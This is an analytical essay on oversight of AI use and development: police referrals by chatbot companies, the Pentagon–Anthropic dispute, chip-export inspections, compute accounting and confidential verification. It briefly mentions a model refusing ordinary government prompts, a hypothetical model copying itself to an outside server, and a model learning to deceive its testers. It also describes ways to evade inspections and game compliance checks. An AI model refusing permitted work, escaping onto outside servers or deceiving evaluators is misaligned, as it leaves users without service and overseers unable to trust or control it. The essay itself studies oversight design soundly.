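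OpenAI had already made a decision that would later draw the opposite criticism, that it failed to alert police. In June 2025 its staff flagged an account that described gun violence. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. According to DW, the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral.

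On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Altman apologised to the town in April. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Canada's justice minister had already threatened to legislate if OpenAI didn't change its practices. The company has since revised its rules and would report the account if it found it today, as Futurism noted.

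The two groups of critics wanted different things. Users were thinking about their own conversations, while the people of Tumbler Ridge were thinking about a stranger's. Critics in February also knew which account had mattered, whereas the employees in June had known only that the account was disturbing.

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued on michaelgeist.ca (2026) that making chatbot companies responsible for reporting private conversations would weaken privacy and encourage the companies to monitor users more closely. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, he compared this to asking Google to monitor emails and report on them. The comparison is fair on privacy, but a chatbot, unlike an email service, replies to messages and might help with a plan described in them.

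Different parts of government in Canada have criticized OpenAI for gathering too much information about people and for telling the police too little about threats. In May, federal and provincial privacy commissioners found that the company's collection of training data had been overly broad, as reported in paNOW's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds* (2026). The two criticisms do not contradict each other, because collecting training data is a separate matter from reporting threats.

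### Where to set the threshold

No threshold can satisfy both groups of critics. Suppose reviewers look at 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 50 belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the reviewers report 500 accounts to the police, including 20 of those 50. Under a looser rule, they report 20,000, including 45 of the 50. They find 25 more attackers with the looser rule, but they also report 19,475 more people who would have hurt nobody, or 779 for each extra attacker.

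A company choosing between these rules on its own has a reason to report too much. The public hears about an attack that the company failed to report, while an unnecessary police visit may be known only to the person visited and a few neighbours. After Tumbler Ridge, managers will probably fear missing an attack more than reporting someone needlessly. Eby wants a single national threshold, which would treat users of different companies alike and make elected politicians answerable for the choice, though they might fear bad publicity as much as the companies do.

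OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about one referral for every 4.5 million users, based on February's user count. The company said the referrals were disrupting violent plots, but Rijo points out that it did not say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to or how the total compared with earlier quarters. A low number could mean that OpenAI was careful about making referrals or that it missed many cases.

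A referral can have serious consequences for a user. In one of the cases OpenAI cited, a Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked context that would have helped them tell whether he was making a plan, writing a story or answering a leading question. Crowdworkers under automated surveillance also complained about missing context.

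A user can appeal against a ban and get the account back, but an appeal to OpenAI cannot restore the 54 days lost after a mistaken referral to the police. Referrals therefore have to be fair from the start, which requires careful review and giving the police the whole conversation. OpenAI has promised a public report on community safety every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. Figures on groundless referrals would help balance the publicity that missed attacks receive.

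Anthropic also reports users. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot, Claude, about violent ideas. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two referrals by the company in six weeks and says it has published no threshold for them. In the other case, a San Francisco user allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive. Any company would report such a threat, but the alleged victim runs the company that did the monitoring. A published standard would make it easier for Anthropic to show that it treats threats against strangers the same way.

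### A customer that rejected the conditions

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to make a supplier drop its conditions and punished the supplier when it refused, something no ordinary user could do.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of the dispute. Anthropic's terms for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans, because it could not see the Department's prompts or shut down a model it had delivered. Software in the government version gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read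 the scores. In the deterrence model, Anthropic's chance of detecting a violation was close to zero, so it relied almost entirely on the Department to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law was written without anticipating what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the Department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree.

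Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Department then formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

The burden of being monitored does not easily explain this episode, because Anthropic was not monitoring the Department. Hegseth objected to the company's legitimacy, arguing that a private company had no right to set limits on lawful military action. Amodei accepted that the Department makes military decisions, but thought a supplier could still decline to sell a product for uses it considered unsafe.

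But the Department also feared that it might be unable to use Claude when it needed to. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander waiting for an answer during an attack could lose lives, so even a small chance of such a delay would be a serious risk. Government lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

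Judges have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under one law, along with the two wider bans. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. She noted that on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier but not to impose such broad penalties.

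In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a second law. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that overly constrained models would shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Department "had ample support" for seeing a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

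Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Another supplier might give up its conditions to avoid such losses, especially if rivals are ready to take the contract. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Department within hours of the Department's break with Anthropic. If every leading developer had banned the same two uses, the Department could not have avoided the bans by switching between them. It might still have tried to force a developer to comply, since Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits.

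The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, and other supporting briefs from technology trade associations. The associations had an interest in the case because the government could treat their members the same way. The Americans whom the surveillance ban would have protected had no part in negotiating the contract.

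### Users who can leave

The condition for buying tracked chips, g ≥ r + sD, also fits a person choosing a chatbot. Under this condition, a user accepts monitoring if the monitored model's added value over the best alternative (g) is at least what the user would pay for privacy (r) plus the chance of a mistaken ban or referral (s) times the damage it would do (D).

A security tester hired by a hospital to break into its network might earn $5,000 a year more with a monitored model than with one she could download. She might also value keeping her client's details private at $1,000, and a ban in the middle of a job would cost her $20,000. If she thinks the chance of a ban is 5%, the expected cost of being monitored is $2,000 and she stays, but at 25% it is $6,000, which is more than she gains, so she leaves.

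Fair procedures can change each of these figures. Strict limits on who reads her conversations reduce r. Clear notice of what triggers a flag reduces s, because she can explain her work in advance or avoid misleading phrases. An appeal that restores her account within a day might reduce D to $2,000. Then even a 25% chance of a ban has an expected cost of only $500, so she stays. A criminal gains little from the same appeal, because the company would uphold the ban. Similar features made monitoring seem fairer to workers, but they could escape it only by giving up their jobs.

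A company's purpose in monitoring also affects how far users expect it to spread. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. Users have more reason to fear those penalties if they expect the company to start policing opinions than if they think the rules will stay focused on serious harm.

Moving to another large provider may not help, since both OpenAI and Anthropic refer users to the police. Users can avoid monitoring by running a downloadable model on their own computers, because its developer never sees the prompts. As those models improve, users give up less by switching, so more of them are in a position to object to monitoring. Honest testers and criminals both have reasons to switch, so a company that monitors clumsily could lose many of its most careful customers along with the dangerous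 ones.

Angry comments are a poor measure of how many people will leave. In the economic experiments on control, people expressed more resentment when it cost them nothing, whereas a user who leaves may have to give up a better model. ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users in February show that the anger of 2025 did not cause a mass departure, but the total can grow even while lawyers, doctors or security testers steadily leave. A better test would follow the same users before and after a company announced a change in monitoring, and compare them with users of a rival that had made no change.

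Even that test would miss people who stay but become more guarded. Someone with violent thoughts may keep using ChatGPT for recipes but stop mentioning the thoughts. The company would keep its customer and record one fewer alarming conversation, but it would lose its chance to steer that person towards help.

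## Can oversight be acceptable to those it watches and still catch cheating?

Some features that make monitoring seem fair can also help cheaters. A user who knows what triggers a flag can avoid typing it, and a data centre that knows when inspectors are coming can remove evidence first. Consultation lets a company shape the rules in its own favour, limiting monitoring to a narrow purpose restricts where inspectors may look, and confidentiality stops outsiders from noticing a careless check.

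### Notice and surprise

Advance notice makes an inspection more useful as well as more polite. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an inspector could confirm that exported chips are where they should be. Before the visit, the company would upload its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. Without this information, inspectors could spend much of the visit finding the right room. Notice also avoids implying that the managers are dishonest, and it gives the site time to cover unrelated secrets, as managed access allows.

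A site can also use the time to set up dummy servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The defendants allegedly put thousands of dummies in a warehouse in Southeast Asia after the real servers had left (Fortune, 2026).

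The Commerce Department was due to check the equipment in December 2025. Before the check, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers, then packed the dummies in the manufacturer's boxes, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the men allegedly posed as a local law firm's assistant during the inspection.

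If the allegations are true, advance notice gave the smugglers time to prepare. But a surprise visit might not have exposed dummies that were already in their boxes. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works. The most reliable check they mention is to switch a chip on and verify its identity using its built-in key.

The Chip Security Act would allow "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that this word is too weak, because a site can move the evidence before the auditors arrive unless inspections are random or at very short notice. But "periodic" doesn't rule out random dates, so the Commerce Department could probably require them in its rules.

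A regulator can tell a company how it will inspect and keep only the date secret. The company could know from the start what inspectors will examine, how long they will stay, what they may photograph and how to dispute a finding. It could keep the serial numbers and rack plan on file and update them every month.

Keeping inspection dates secret can make cheating riskier without adding visits. Suppose Marram, the hypothetical developer, plans a banned training run that will take 60 days. If inspectors come on the first day of every quarter, Marram can avoid being caught by fitting the run between two visits. If a computer instead decides at random each morning whether to send inspectors, with a 4 in 365 chance of a visit, Marram still gets four visits a year on average, but the chance of at least one during the run is 1 − (361/365)^60, or about 48%. With a $10 million fine, the expected penalty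 rises from nothing to $4.8 million. Doubling the average number of visits to eight would raise the chance to 74%.

The draw has to continue after the fourth visit. If the regulator always stopped at four, a company that had its fourth in August could cheat until January without risking another visit.

Honest companies would get no more visits than before, but they would always have to be ready for one. A random draw may also offend managers less than an official's decision to turn up unannounced, because the draw doesn't single anyone out.

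Avellar and Grunewald also describe a surprise check that doesn't require an inspector to enter the building. The regulator would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A smuggler who had sent the chip to China would have to get it back in time. The disruption should be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in one group of 1,056 advanced chips.

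Nobody has yet used return requests to enforce chip export controls. Doing so would require embassy staff who could recognise a fake, and a central register of chips and their owners. Many foreign buyers would dislike the register more than an occasional visit.

### Consultation and capture

Companies can point out problems that a regulator would miss. For example, a law such as California's Senate Bill 53 needs rules for which computing counts towards its threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes letting developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing images of child abuse from training data. Otherwise a developer close to the threshold could avoid regulation by doing less of this work. A developer's engineers would probably notice this incentive before a legislator did.

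But companies can also use their expertise to create loopholes, which is one way for an industry to capture its regulator. In 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, published guidelines for counting compute. According to Casper and colleagues, the guidelines count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and abandoned versions of a model.

Suppose Marram uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train its final model, another 3 × 10^25 on a "teacher" model that produces training material for the final one, and 2 × 10^25 on versions it abandons. The total, 1.4 × 10^26, is above California's threshold of 10^26, but Marram is below the threshold if only the final training run counts.

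A reasonable defence of the Forum's approach is that an abandoned version can't hurt anyone. Casper and colleagues reply that developers often train several versions and keep the best, so the discarded versions helped produce the one they kept. They aren't neutral either, since one of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, and the other two have held its fellowships.

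A regulator can listen to companies without leaving the decision to them. Their engineers know best how long a change will take or what it might break, but have no special authority on how much risk the public should accept. When a company says a measure is impossible, the regulator could ask for the claim in writing, with test results. That would have been useful in the dispute over whether chip tracking is feasible.

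It also matters who else takes part. Huizenga's amendment on chip security calls for "robust consultation with the public" but lets the Commerce Department decide the form. If the department only invites written comments on technical drafts, most will come from companies that can pay people to write them. The department could also pay independent engineers to look for ways to cheat under each draft. If the engineers found more loopholes after the industry's changes than before, the consultation would have weakened the rule, even if companies liked the result.

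### A narrow purpose and unexpected dangers

People accept monitoring more readily when it collects only what its purpose requires. A narrow purpose also limits the harm a dishonest or overzealous monitor can do. Baker and colleagues focused their proposals for verifying AI agreements on work that takes thousands of advanced chips several months. They acknowledge that this focus could miss dangerous smaller-scale uses, but it also limits the potential for government overreach.

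Inspectors who check only what a government or company has declared can miss the worst violations. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of nuclear facilities. Avellar and Grunewald say this contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a much broader range of information about each country.

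With AI, regulators may not know which dangers to look for. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect it will be hard to list every worrying capability in advance. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon would not reveal that the model had learned to deceive its testers.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce a ban on certain kinds of AI research. Its options include running classifiers on everything people type into AI models, everything the models write and every tool they use. This might expose a secret research project, but it would also scan the conversations of hundreds of millions of people who have nothing to do with AI research.

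A better compromise is to keep routine checks narrow and write down in advance what would justify a wider one. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to ambiguous evidence. The monitor could ask for an explanation, then run a focused investigation, then demand more intrusive checks in one area, and eventually call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalty.

An inspector counting Marram's chips might see an alert that a model has copied itself to an outside server. It would be absurd to ignore the alert because the inspector came only to count chips. The rules could let inspectors report any sign of a threat to life to a named official, who could then authorise a search for that threat alone. They could also forbid inspectors to pass on unrelated discoveries, such as a tax problem or a product's launch date. Marram would know about this exception before it let anyone in.

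Employees can also report dangers that nobody thought to list. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, staff could see some of what their employer had told the monitor, meet the monitor regularly in person and report false claims anonymously, perhaps for a reward. The company would not have to hand over any more data.

Oversight that relies on insiders to notice violations works best when many people know what the company is doing. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may be in a position to notice a violation.

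### Checking secrets without revealing them

Developers want inspectors' findings kept secret, to protect their models and methods from thieves and rivals. But if a regulator says only that a company has passed, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator checked carefully or showed the company favouritism.

Confidential verification could ease this conflict by letting a monitor check secret work without learning the details. Suppose the law requires any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to pass a biological weapons test before release. Combining methods that Baker and colleagues describe, Marram could show that it had obeyed as follows:

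1. Marram declares its large computing clusters and what it used them for, including the models, data and code. Encryption stops the monitor's staff from reading the declaration.
2. While training is under way, Marram commits to its records by sending the monitor a hash of each file. A hash is a short string of characters, calculated from the file, that doesn't reveal what the file says. If Marram later alters the file, the hash will no longer match.
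3. A trusted computer cluster decrypts the records, confirms that they match the hashes and repeats randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the results agree. It also runs the weapons test on the finished model.
4. The cluster releases only a verdict, such as "passed", "failed" or "needs investigation".

Both sides have to trust the cluster. The monitor would supply the chips and protect them from tampering, so Marram couldn't fake the result. Marram would control what left the building, so the monitor couldn't steal the model. A verdict of one or two words is too short to contain a model.

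Repeating a small part of the training can expose widespread false records. Suppose Marram's records divide the training into 1,000 segments, 50 of which are false. If the cluster repeats 60 at random, it has about a 96% chance of choosing at least one false segment. If only five are false, the chance is about 27%.

The monitor also has to check that Marram has declared all its work. Suppose Marram runs 20,000 chips for 145 days, or 2.9 million chip-days, enough for about 10^26 operations. If the declared work explains only 2.6 million chip-days, the missing 300,000 would be enough to train another model with 10^25 operations, the European Union's threshold. Power meters could help show whether the chips were idle or busy during that time.

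Petrie and colleagues would put the checking equipment beside the chips instead. Each AI chip would share a sealed case with a "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything going in and out. Processors in different cases could combine their records into a signed statement, for example that a model had used fewer than a certain number of operations, without giving the exact number. If someone tried to open a case, the device would erase its secret signing key.

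The same device could be set up to block forbidden work, which would revive chip buyers' fear of a remote shut-off. Petrie and colleagues treat blocking as optional. They also suggest requiring regular software updates, perhaps every three months, and disabling chips that miss one, which a buyer who agreed to be checked might not accept.

Much of this technology is not ready. The table draws on Baker and colleagues, Petrie and colleagues, and Avellar and Grunewald.

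| Method | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips on site | In use | Expensive, and a site can stage what they see |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Could start soon | Nobody knows how many violations they would reveal |
| Secure chips run tests on a secret model | Tried in a pilot | Skilled attackers could probably break in |
| A trusted cluster repeats parts of the training | Needs research | Developers might fake records that pass, and both sides must trust the cluster |
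| Power meters reveal undeclared work | Needs research | Estimates are too rough to catch small violations |
| Guarantee processors in sealed cases | Design stage | The cases must withstand attack by a government |

The pilot involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It used confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets a program work on data without the chip's operator seeing it. The feature is already on the market, but it isn't secure enough for an agreement between rival states. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related security technology.

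Progress since those 2025 reports has been limited. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most were the least mature. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. He recommends using equipment that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of waiting for equipment that nobody can tamper with.

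Until the technology is ready, monitors will have to rely more on people. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for missing technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only four include checks built into chips. An agreement signed soon would therefore be more intrusive than one signed in ten years, so companies that want less intrusive oversight have a reason to help pay for research on the technology.

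Even if confidential verification worked perfectly, a verdict of "passed" wouldn't show the public that the test was a good one. The regulator could publish the rule, the general method, the number of checks and failures, and any cases where a company refused access, while keeping the model and code secret. It might also have to keep some test questions secret, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to pass.

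An automatic test also finds only what its designers thought to look for. A human expert could follow up a strange result, but would learn secrets while doing so. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might one day do this work, since their operators could wipe their memories afterwards. Each side would then need to be sure that nobody had trained the auditor to favour the other.

### Passing the check without reducing the danger

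A company can tell the truth, pass every check and still defeat the purpose of a rule, as truckers did when they kept to their legal hours but drove less safely. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a long safety plan and run every required test without making its model much safer.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, explain why this can be profitable. In their mathematical model, an AI company must be open enough to checks to satisfy its customers' purchasing rules. It also decides how much to spend on preventing harm, which is harder for outsiders to see. It does exactly as much as the purchasing rules require and no more. Its effort to prevent harm, e, is

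e = P(H + A) / k

P is the size of the penalty, and k measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises. H is the company's exposure to evidence from its own disclosures and its customers' checks, and A is its exposure to independent audits. Customers who can't easily switch suppliers have less reason to look for problems, because they can do little about them. This lowers H, so the company puts less effort into prevention.

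In a worked example, P and k are both 1, and the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing.

| Situation | Openness to checks | Effort to prevent harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching is hard, no independent audits | 0.20 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Switching is easier, no independent audits | 0.20 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Switching is easier, strong independent audits | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0% |

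The company is equally open to checks in all three situations, so a regulator that looked only at its paperwork could not tell the situations apart. In the third, customers stop checking altogether because the audits leave them nothing to find. If the auditors later became careless, there might be nobody else checking.

The numbers are invented, and the model includes only the cost-based explanation. The company in the model doesn't care about preventing harm for its own sake, though real managers often do. Fair treatment might make them care more, and managers who care about a rule's purpose are less likely to be satisfied with passing the check. But a regulator can't see how much managers care, so it still needs evidence about results.

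Burnat and Davidson recommend a legal right to independent audits, outside reporting of incidents, and liability for harm whether or not an inspector found the problem first. A regulator could also change some of its tests without warning. If Marram did much better on the published tests than on the new ones, it had probably prepared for the published tests instead of reducing the danger.

### How to test the whole approach

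Hardly any studies have measured, at the same sites, both how fair an inspection seems to the people inspected and how much cheating it prevents. A trial could measure both, but it would need more sites than the few leading developers can provide, so foreign data centres that buy American chips would be a better place to start. The Commerce Department could require participation as a condition of an export licence, because a trial limited to volunteers would leave out most smugglers.

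Suppose 240 data centres take part in an experiment. Researchers would decide three things at random for each one: whether inspections come on fixed or secret dates, whether managers can help revise the procedures beforehand, and whether they can appeal to an independent reviewer. This gives eight combinations with 30 sites in each. The frequency of visits, the information collected and the penalties would be the same everywhere. To test the effect of cost, researchers could also pay half the sites in every group for the staff time spent on each report.

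Managers would rate how fair the process was and say whether they wanted to keep it. Researchers would record what the sites reported voluntarily, how often inspectors wrongly accused them, how many breaches inspectors found, and how much the process cost.

Secret inspection dates might uncover more cheating even if they also deterred some, so the number of breaches found could be misleading. A separate team should therefore make a surprise visit to every site at the end and run the same checks at each. Serious breaches may also be too rare for a reliable comparison. If the team found 12 among the 120 sites without an appeal and six among the 120 with one, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven.

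Planted mistakes would provide more data. A chipmaker could send each site one more chip than the paperwork listed and see whether the site reported it. Sites would know that such tests might happen, but not when. If 90 of 120 consulted sites reported the extra chip, compared with 72 of 120 other sites, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 75.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against each explanation.

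| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Consultation and appeals improve fairness ratings but not reporting or breaches | Fairness changes opinions, not conduct |
| Paying for staff time improves reporting, and consultation adds nothing | The cost-based explanation is right |
| Consulted sites report more planted mistakes, though reporting costs them the same | The fairness explanation is right, at least in part |
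| Consulted sites are more satisfied but commit more breaches | Consultation has weakened the rules |
| Secret dates reduce breaches without reducing voluntary reports | Surprise does little damage to goodwill |

The first two results would be serious evidence against the fairness hypothesis. A supporter could still argue that fairness prevents lobbying and lawsuits, so the researchers should also count those over several years.

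Researchers could randomly choose which quarters a frontier developer has announced inspections and which it has surprise ones, then compare the two kinds of quarter within each developer. A developer might stay careful for months after a surprise visit, which would make the comparison less clear. Because there are so few frontier developers, it may be more useful to hire a team to try, with a developer's permission, to hide a harmless training run from inspectors who don't know when or where it will happen. This would show how much the inspectors miss, which surveys of managers can't measure.
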